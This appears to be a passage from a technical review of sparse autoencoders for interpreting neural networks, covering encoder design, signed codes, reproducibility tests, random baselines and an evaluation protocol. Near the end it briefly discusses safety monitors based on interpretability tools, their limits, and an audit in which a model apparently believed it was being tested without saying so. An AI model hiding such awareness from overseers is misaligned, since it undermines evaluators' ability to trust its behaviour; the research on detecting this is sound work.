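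*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. When features outnumber dimensions and an input can contain two or more of them, an encoder with one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity can't compute the right code for every input, even if full sparse inference could. This shortfall is called the *amortisation gap*. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each input. O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with extra layers could give more interpretable features on GPT-2. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that poor inference may also help explain why SAEs don't always find the same features in different models.

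A better encoder may not help much if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, including combinations of features that were absent from training. Full sparse inference using the true dictionary stayed accurate with up to 10,000 features. When it used an SAE's dictionary, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because the learned features pointed in substantially wrong directions.

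Conventional sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, recovered 100 features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples but also failed with 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained text classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. Accuracy averaged 95.8 per cent with sparse coding, 94.6 per cent with a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. Full inference is therefore feasible at that size, but it improved accuracy only slightly in this test.

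### From word vectors to language models

Earlier work on language deliberately used nonnegative codes. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) adapted Hoyer's nonnegative sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, because previous studies had linked nonnegativity to interpretability. *SPINE* (2017) used an autoencoder for the same purpose and chose an activation function that kept its codes nonnegative.

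In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. showed that SAEs could extract interpretable features from transformers, as O'Neill et al. recount. In 2024, Gao et al. trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, Templeton et al. extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Lieberum et al. released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. The first of these SAEs used ReLU encoders, which make the codes nonnegative, and the later JumpReLU and TopK versions kept them nonnegative.

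### The case for signed codes

Suppose a language model represents gender along one direction d, with "man" on one side and "woman" on the other. A signed code can describe both with one feature, while a nonnegative code needs two, d and −d, and loses one side if the dictionary has room for only one. Zhu and colleagues show an AbsTopK feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

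The paper compares JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, using seven tasks. Six of the tasks, each tested at two layers in each of the four models, give 48 comparisons. AbsTopK had the best score in 40, tied in one and lost in seven, although the paper describes it as better across the whole suite.

One of these tasks starts with a classifier trained on examples of male professors and female nurses, and measures how well removing features stops it from relying on gender. AbsTopK averaged 0.25, JumpReLU 0.21 and TopK 0.19. AbsTopK scored highest in every comparison on this task and one other, but a 2026 audit questioned the reliability of both tasks.

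The seventh task was steering models towards safer responses without damaging their general knowledge. AbsTopK had higher safety scores than the nonnegative SAEs in all four layers tested. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by an average of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for each of the others.

Every SAE in these comparisons had the same number of features for a given model, which favours signed codes because m features can represent 2m directions in a signed code but only m in a nonnegative one. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the nonnegative SAE twice as many features as the signed one (32,768 against 16,384). Both were *gated* SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from its amount, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the amounts.

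They compared signed and nonnegative SAEs at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active features per token, the variance explained by the signed SAE ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher than that explained by the nonnegative SAE. The signed SAE's share of *dead features*, which never activate, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

The dead features also make the result less surprising. On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, at settings where both SAEs preserved the model's predictions equally well, 73 per cent of the nonnegative features were dead, compared with 0.4 per cent of the signed ones, which left about 8,800 working features in the nonnegative SAE and 16,300 in the signed one. The signed SAE explained more variance than a nonnegative SAE of the same width on MLP outputs, but slightly less on attention outputs.

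### Do the two signs have opposite meanings?

Signed features could improve reconstruction even if their two sides don't represent one concept. Wieciech and colleagues tested whether the sides were related in 150 features that were active in both directions. They gave two language models text that activated each side, without identifying the method that had produced the feature, and had the models judge how the sides were related.

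Only 2 of the 135 features with a consensus judgement had sides with opposite meanings. One of these contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones. The sides were unrelated in 64 per cent of cases, about the same as for random pairs of features (65 per cent). For AbsTopK features, the figure was only slightly lower, at 59 per cent. The judges agreed only moderately and often couldn't interpret both sides, so they may have missed some opposites. However, both judges correctly labelled all four clear examples included as a check.

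The audit also casts doubt on the main argument against nonnegativity. If nonnegative SAEs often split two-sided concepts, pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions should often have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues examined 30 such pairs from the ordinary gated SAE, and 63 per cent had unrelated meanings.

A signed dictionary can save space by using one direction for unrelated features that rarely occur together. Suppose two equally strong features never occur together and the cosine of the angle between them is c ≤ 0. The best single direction for both loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared strength, which is zero if they are opposites and half if they are perpendicular. Training may produce such pairings despite the loss when dictionary directions are scarce, and the objective doesn't require the pairings to make sense to a person.

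Steering with a signed feature in opposite directions has opposite effects on the model's next-word predictions. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to a large positive value and then a large negative one, and found an average correlation of −0.83 between the resulting changes in predictions. When they instead activated the two members of a nearly opposite pair of nonnegative features, the changes were positively correlated.

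This doesn't mean that steering requires signed codes. One can subtract a feature's direction even if its code is never negative, as Shafran and colleagues did when steering with semi-NMF. Wieciech and colleagues didn't compare adding and subtracting a single nonnegative feature, which would be a fairer test of whether signed training matters for steering.

### The case for nonnegative codes

A nonnegative value is easy to interpret because zero means the feature is absent and larger values mean more of it. A signed feature needs one label for positive values and another for negative values, and the audit suggests that the two labels will usually be unrelated. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) keep their codes nonnegative to explain data as a combination of positive contributions.

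Opposite concepts also don't have to lie along a single direction. If one signed feature represents both "man" and "woman", their contributions can cancel in a sentence that mentions both, giving it the same code as a sentence that mentions neither. If the model represents them along directions that aren't exactly opposite, two nonnegative features can record both. Using two features isn't necessarily inefficient, since efficient codes can also use separate ON and OFF units for the two sides of a variable.

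Allowing signed codes also removes one source of uniqueness. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data would give approximately the same features and codes, apart from their order and sign. Flipping the signs of a feature and its code values together is harmless, but without nonnegativity a sparsity penalty can favour mixtures of the true factors, as it did for the uniform factors discussed earlier.

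This matters less when factors are rare, as many concepts in text are. The evaluations by Zhu and colleagues and by Wieciech and colleagues focus on reconstruction, steering and meaning, so they don't settle whether signed features are less reproducible. Current evidence supports using signed codes to fit more into a dictionary, but not to make its features easier to interpret.

### The shape of a concept

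The arrangement of a concept's examples also affects whether an encoder can isolate it. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, no single feature of either type can respond only to the middle one. A TopK feature must also have one of the k largest activations, so its active region can have a more flexible shape, but TopK uses the same number of features for every input.

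Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters, each representing a concept. They scored features with F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that activate a feature with the share of activating examples that belong to the concept, and equals 1 for a perfect match. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did only moderately well on both.

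In the second test, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK used the same number of features for all five, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more directions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of directions. The cluster with 6 directions needed a k of about 8.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both cases. Each feature has a prototype, and the encoder converts the squared distances between the input and the prototypes into nonnegative values that sum to one. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and varied its number of features in the second. The tests suited SpaDE because the concepts were mutually exclusive and separated by distance. Hindupur and colleagues note that SpaDE can produce overly specialised features, and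 they don't claim it is best for all data.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for a ReLU encoder to isolate a concept in a finite set of examples. One feature can isolate the concept only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other examples. A group of features that must all be active can isolate it if the concept's hull contains no other examples. On the line above, one feature that is active above 1.5 and another that is active below 2.5 together isolate the middle concept. No group can isolate a concept made up of the examples at 1 and 3, because its hull contains the example at 2.

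In their artificial data, the F1 for a cluster surrounded by others rose from 0.41 with one ReLU feature to 0.89 with seven, and from 0.44 with one TopK feature to 0.96 with three. They also tested 15 concepts, made up of ten classes of photographs and five review ratings. The best ReLU result used several features for 13 of the concepts, but a single TopK feature gave the best overall result for 12. A ReLU feature that looks mixed may therefore still provide a useful boundary when combined with others, and labelling features one at a time can miss concepts that the dictionary represents well.

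Suitable features can exist under these conditions, but training may not find them. Widening the dictionary often causes *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. Splitting can separate meanings that the broad feature mixed. But the conditions apply at any width, so splitting cannot help a ReLU encoder isolate a concept if the convex hull of its examples contains examples without the concept.

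### Choosing an encoder, a sparsity level and a width

ReLU with an absolute-value penalty is the simplest encoder, but it shrinks activations. In the table above, it reduced 0.9 to 0.6. To check for shrinkage, one can keep each input's active features fixed and refit their amounts by least squares. If most amounts grow, the encoder was shrinking them. TopK, JumpReLU and gated encoders largely avoid shrinkage. TopK is convenient for setting the number of active features directly, while JumpReLU and gated encoders suit inputs that differ a lot in complexity. A signed encoder is worth trying when the dictionary has to be small, provided that someone labels the positive and negative sides of each feature separately.

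The choice of sparsity level, k, involves a trade-off between reconstruction and coherence. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on three vision models. For CLIP on ImageNet photographs, raising k from 32 to 128 increased the variance explained from 77.5 to 87.3 per cent, but the images that activated each feature became less alike, with the average similarity score falling from 0.50 to 0.42. A TopK SAE also reconstructs inputs worse if the user changes k after training.

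An additional penalty can improve this trade-off. Jacquier and colleagues penalised the activations that TopK would discard, which raised the similarity score in all 18 settings with almost no effect on reconstruction. They also penalised the sum of the activations divided by their Euclidean length, the ratio used in Hoyer's sparseness measure. This second penalty made the SAE less sensitive to later changes in k but usually produced more dead features.

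When many features are dead, the dictionary is effectively smaller than its width, so making it narrower may do little harm. A less strict sparsity level can also help. In one layer of Pythia-1B, 72.5 per cent of AbsTopK features were dead with k = 16, compared with 50 per cent with k = 64. Resetting dead features during training can also help, as can adding a loss that uses them to reconstruct what the active features missed. Wieciech and colleagues' signed SAE instead uses an extra loss to train the part of the encoder that decides whether a feature is active. When they removed this loss, 98 per cent of the features died.

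Split features are harder to notice because each narrow feature may look sensible. One check is to train a narrower SAE and see whether one of its features covers the same examples as several features in the wide SAE. A wider dictionary can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues found that, at similar sparsity, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer features to represent a concept, whereas width mattered little for TopK SAEs.

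A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". If two perpendicular features of length 1 represent these facts, each with an amount of 1, the absolute-value penalty is 2. A single feature of length 1 that combines them needs an amount of only 1.41, so the penalty favours an "st" feature that includes the "s" direction. The general "s" feature is then inactive on those words.

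In one TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the "s" feature did not activate on 682 tokens that start with "s". Of these, 306 activated an "st" feature instead, which also responded to the fragment "estanding". Allowing more features to be active reduced this absorption. The share of a specific feature's tokens that also activated the general feature rose from 41 to 91 and then 99 per cent, but by 99 per cent the general feature had begun to respond to unrelated things.

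## Testing whether the features found are real

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and a dictionary that passes one can fail another. For example, a feature can have a clear label but disappear when researchers retrain the SAE, or it can reappear in every run but play no part in what the network does.

### Planting features and looking for them

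With artificial data, the true features are known, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them. Olshausen and Field used this test for sparse coding, and Spratling used it for NMF. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied it to SAEs with a large dictionary. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They gave every SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

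They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features over a batch, and Matryoshka learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. They measured success by the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest learned one. The closest of 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.35 to a planted feature.

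TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the planted features when all of them were equally common. The other three architectures recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. In a second version, features differed widely in frequency, as they seem to in real networks. All four SAEs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

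Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. In these data, the most common 8 per cent of features account for roughly 55 per cent of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct a good deal while ignoring the other features. The artificial data also contain no noise, so the true features and codes would explain 100 per cent of the variance, and a score of 71 per cent is clearly a failure. The same score might look respectable on real activations, where nobody knows the best achievable score.

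Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on the number of active features. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but recovering planted features is only evidence that a method works on data that fit its model.

### Training the dictionary again

Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same data from a different random start tests whether the data determine the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this and got substantially different features, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

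Features that differ between runs can still be meaningful. Suppose one run learns two perpendicular features and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match, yet both pairs span the same plane. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in SAEs. The features that changed between runs contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they fell into small subspaces that did reappear. This is the same mixing ambiguity, confined to groups of features. In such cases, a label for a single feature isn't reproducible even though the group is.

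To test how reproducibility depends on the amount of data, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows how often both pairings gave a feature the same partner, and how often they did so with both similarities above 0.7.

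| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: also above 0.7 | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Being paired is weak evidence that two features mean the same thing. In one moderately similar pair, the small SAE's feature responded to medical topics, but its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a highly similar pair, both features responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

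These figures may still overstate the agreement between runs. Two of the three pairs given as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs began with the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from the shared start. The effect of data is also hard to isolate. Ghosh and colleagues say that the number of training steps was fixed, but also that they used each activation once. Both can't be true if a run with batches of 2,048 saw only 5 million activations, so the small runs may have trained for fewer steps.

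Reconstruction seemed to need much less data. The usual measure, *loss recovered*, is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions as good as before, and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero. One ReLU SAE scored 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million, so the remaining damage was about 40 per cent larger with the smaller dataset. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had already complained that such scores make SAEs look better than they are. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

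Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data makes training runs agree if the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of the features, and if training finds it. Both conditions are in doubt, so more data may not make runs agree. Even when runs do agree, the features may not be real. PCA, for example, returns the same features every time, whether or not they generated the data.

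### Comparing with features that could not learn

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a method that learned little would get. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest as usual:

- The *frozen decoder* has random features that never change. Only the encoder learns, so it has to find the best use for them.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each feature move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more, which is an angle of at most 37 degrees.
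- The *frozen encoder* computes each feature's activation from a random direction. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from an ordinary SAE's training run. After 5 per cent of training, the SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its features had barely moved from their starting directions.

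All the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

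*Probing* measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, and *causal editing* measures how cleanly one can change a fact by changing the code. A third test scores automatically written labels.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results by comparing the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. The best baselines scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieves all three of these baseline scores. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but is worse at probing, and the frozen decoder is close on probing but far behind on editing.

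Each test included 30 individual comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so there may be real differences even where the results weren't significant.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start that training prefers. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of reaching a given true direction, but it can get much closer than a random direction would. Tightening the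 limit to a cosine of 0.95 lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

The frozen decoder is a stricter control on the features, but its encoder still learns freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and labels and probing depend only on that. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a feature's direction is meaningful. The frozen encoder is the only baseline whose activations come from random directions. Its labels were much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7.

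The results are stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way. Random features get a probing score of 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence of successful feature learning. The researchers found the same pattern for TopK, so its success with planted features did not carry over to real activations.

The network's own units are another useful baseline. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people misread the early evidence for superposition, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of units in the last layer of an improved image network are easy to interpret. Whether or not that holds widely, a learned dictionary should do better than the units it replaces. One can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which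 SAEs found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers.

### Labels and how to score them

Lee and Seung inspected features one by one, but large dictionaries have too many for that, so one language model usually labels the features and another scores the labels. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 pieces of text that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model used the description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

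This detects labels that have nothing to do with the feature, but it scores labels that are too broad too highly. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of 1,000, and its label correctly classifies 95 per cent of the active texts and 95 per cent of the inactive ones. The score is 0.95. In ordinary text, though, about 98 per cent of the texts that match the label would not activate the feature, because inactive texts are so much more common. A label such as "mathematics" can score well for a feature that responds only to integrals, since randomly chosen texts rarely contain any mathematics. Testing the label on mathematical texts that don't activate the feature would reveal the mistake.

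The label score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues compared random training data with data selected to be as varied as possible, a selection that favoured unusually large activations. The varied data gave better label scores in 79 per cent of matched comparisons but worse reconstructions.

### Prediction

In the probing test, Korznikov and colleagues looked for features that identify a profession, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, among other things. For each concept, they chose the feature whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept, then trained a classifier on that feature alone. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will probably track the concept fairly well by luck, which helps explain why the random baselines did so well. When the classifier could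 use five features, the gap widened slightly, with the trained SAE scoring 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80.

A successful probe shows that the code contains information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. Correctly predicting something new about the network's behaviour is more convincing, because the prediction could easily have failed. Gao and colleagues did this when a circuit in their sparse model led them to expect mistakes on long nested lists.

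### Adding and removing features

Interventions test whether a network uses a feature. Adding the feature shows whether it is enough to change the output, and removing it shows whether the network depends on it. Neither result is easy to interpret on its own. Removing one of four features that carry the same information may do almost nothing, and adding any large vector to a network's activations is likely to change its output.

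The causal editing test measures whether editing features can change one fact without damaging others. Given a sentence about Paris, it replaces some of the feature amounts for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same.

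An edit that changes nothing would therefore score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every version of the SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, trained or not. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Only layer 12 of Gemma gives much evidence about whether trained features allow better edits. There the trained SAE clearly beat the two baselines with strictly frozen parts and tied with the soft-frozen one.

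Steering experiments need similar controls, such as a random direction of the same length and a simple supervised method like difference-in-means. Semi-NMF features often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though a typical semi-NMF feature steered only weakly. A feature's connections to later parts of a model may also help predict whether it will steer the model, according to a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

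### Concepts that lie on a curve

Most of these tests assume that each concept has its own feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperatures, years, colours and days of the week. They ran sentences that differed mainly in one of these concepts through Llama 3.1 8B, then plotted the model's activations along their first few principal components. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. Such curves and surfaces are called *manifolds*.

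The plots alone would be weak evidence, because sentences that vary in only one respect are likely to produce a simple shape. But moving the activations from one day's average towards the next day's changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

A sparse code can describe a loop in more than one way. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular features with signed codes can describe them all. With nonnegative codes, four features are enough, one for each compass direction. The dictionary can also have one feature for each day. The absolute values of the codes add up to 1.27 on average with compass directions and to 1 with separate days, so a sparsity penalty favours separate days if the dictionary has room for them. But one can then tell that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday only by comparing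 the features' directions.

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE *captures* a manifold when a small, fixed group of features describes all of it, and *tiles* it when different features cover different regions. In *dilution*, a messier kind of tiling, many overlapping features are active at each point. They prove that an idealised sparse code captures a manifold lying in k dimensions if k of the features span those dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and any two features in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a loop in a plane (k = 2).

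The first test used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. They broke the shapes into pieces when fewer features were active and diluted them when more were.

Five kinds of SAE were trained on Llama with 64 to 256 active features, and only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance were analysed. None of the architectures captured the manifolds compactly. Most represented calendar years with some features that followed the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that followed the decade.

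This could explain some of the failures described above. Two runs may divide a loop at different places, so their features disagree even though both describe the loop accurately. Adding one feature may push the activations off the loop instead of along it. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement between runs comes from such cases. Loops also can't explain why SAEs missed most of the planted features, because those were all single directions.

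Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features with related activity, so that they can find the shapes without knowing them in advance. They record only whether each feature is active, then fit a model that estimates how strongly each pair of features is linked, given the activity of the rest. Both positive and negative links matter, because features that capture a shape together tend to be active at the same time, while features that tile it tend to exclude one another. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Similarity between the features' directions did not separate the known groups. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the links.

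### Where the features have been useful

An SAE can be useful without finding a single correct dictionary. If a feature suggests that a model is relying on something unexpected, an experiment can test this directly, and it matters little whether another run would have found the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues cite successful uses of this kind, including debugging deployed models and identifying candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. CRISP, which suppresses SAE features, also erased knowledge more thoroughly than removing semi-NMF features did. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs "a valuable tool" when introducing a version that averages over a turn of conversation.

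SAEs have a weaker record on tasks that simpler methods can also do. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs did worse than other methods on practical tasks, including one in which even simple baselines were better at steering language models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in March 2025 and said it was giving SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems.

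Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Another is a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to serve as the main defence.

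One of these tools is an autoencoder whose code is text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. A description is much easier to read than a list of feature amounts. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, as in an SAE, and doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

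### A protocol

Barez and colleagues describe growing pressure for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The steps below apply that standard to a dictionary learned by any of the methods above, including NMF, though the steps on steering apply only to features of a network.

1. **State the claim.** "These features are parts", "each feature follows one factor" and "the network uses these features" need different evidence. Only the last requires an intervention.
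2. **For parts, measure cancellation.** Add up the absolute values of everything the active features contribute to an input, and divide by the sum of the absolute values of the reconstruction. The result is 1 if nothing cancels. In the earlier four-pixel example it is 1 for the two bars, but 2 when "whole image" and "top minus bottom" combine to describe a single bar.
3. **Plant features.** Generate data with a similar number of dimensions, level of sparsity and spread of frequencies, and count how many planted features the method recovers. Count common and rare ones separately.
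4. **Retrain.** Use at least three different random starts and, if possible, different halves of the data. Match the features one to one and report how many are closely similar. If single features disagree, check whether groups of them span the same subspace, and if so, interpret the groups.
5. **Run the baselines.** Put the raw units, PCA and partly random dictionaries through every test used to support the claim. Report the difference from the best baseline, with its variation between runs, and work out what doing nothing would score.
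6. **Test the labels on new examples.** Choose the features at random, include weak activations and near misses, and estimate how often the label would be wrong in ordinary data.
7. **Predict, then intervene.** Write down what adding or removing a feature should do before trying it. Compare the effect with that of a random direction of equal length and with a simple supervised method, and check what else changed.

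Steps 4 and 6 may be enough for exploring a dataset, but a monitor that people rely on for safety needs every step that applies, repeated whenever the underlying model changes.
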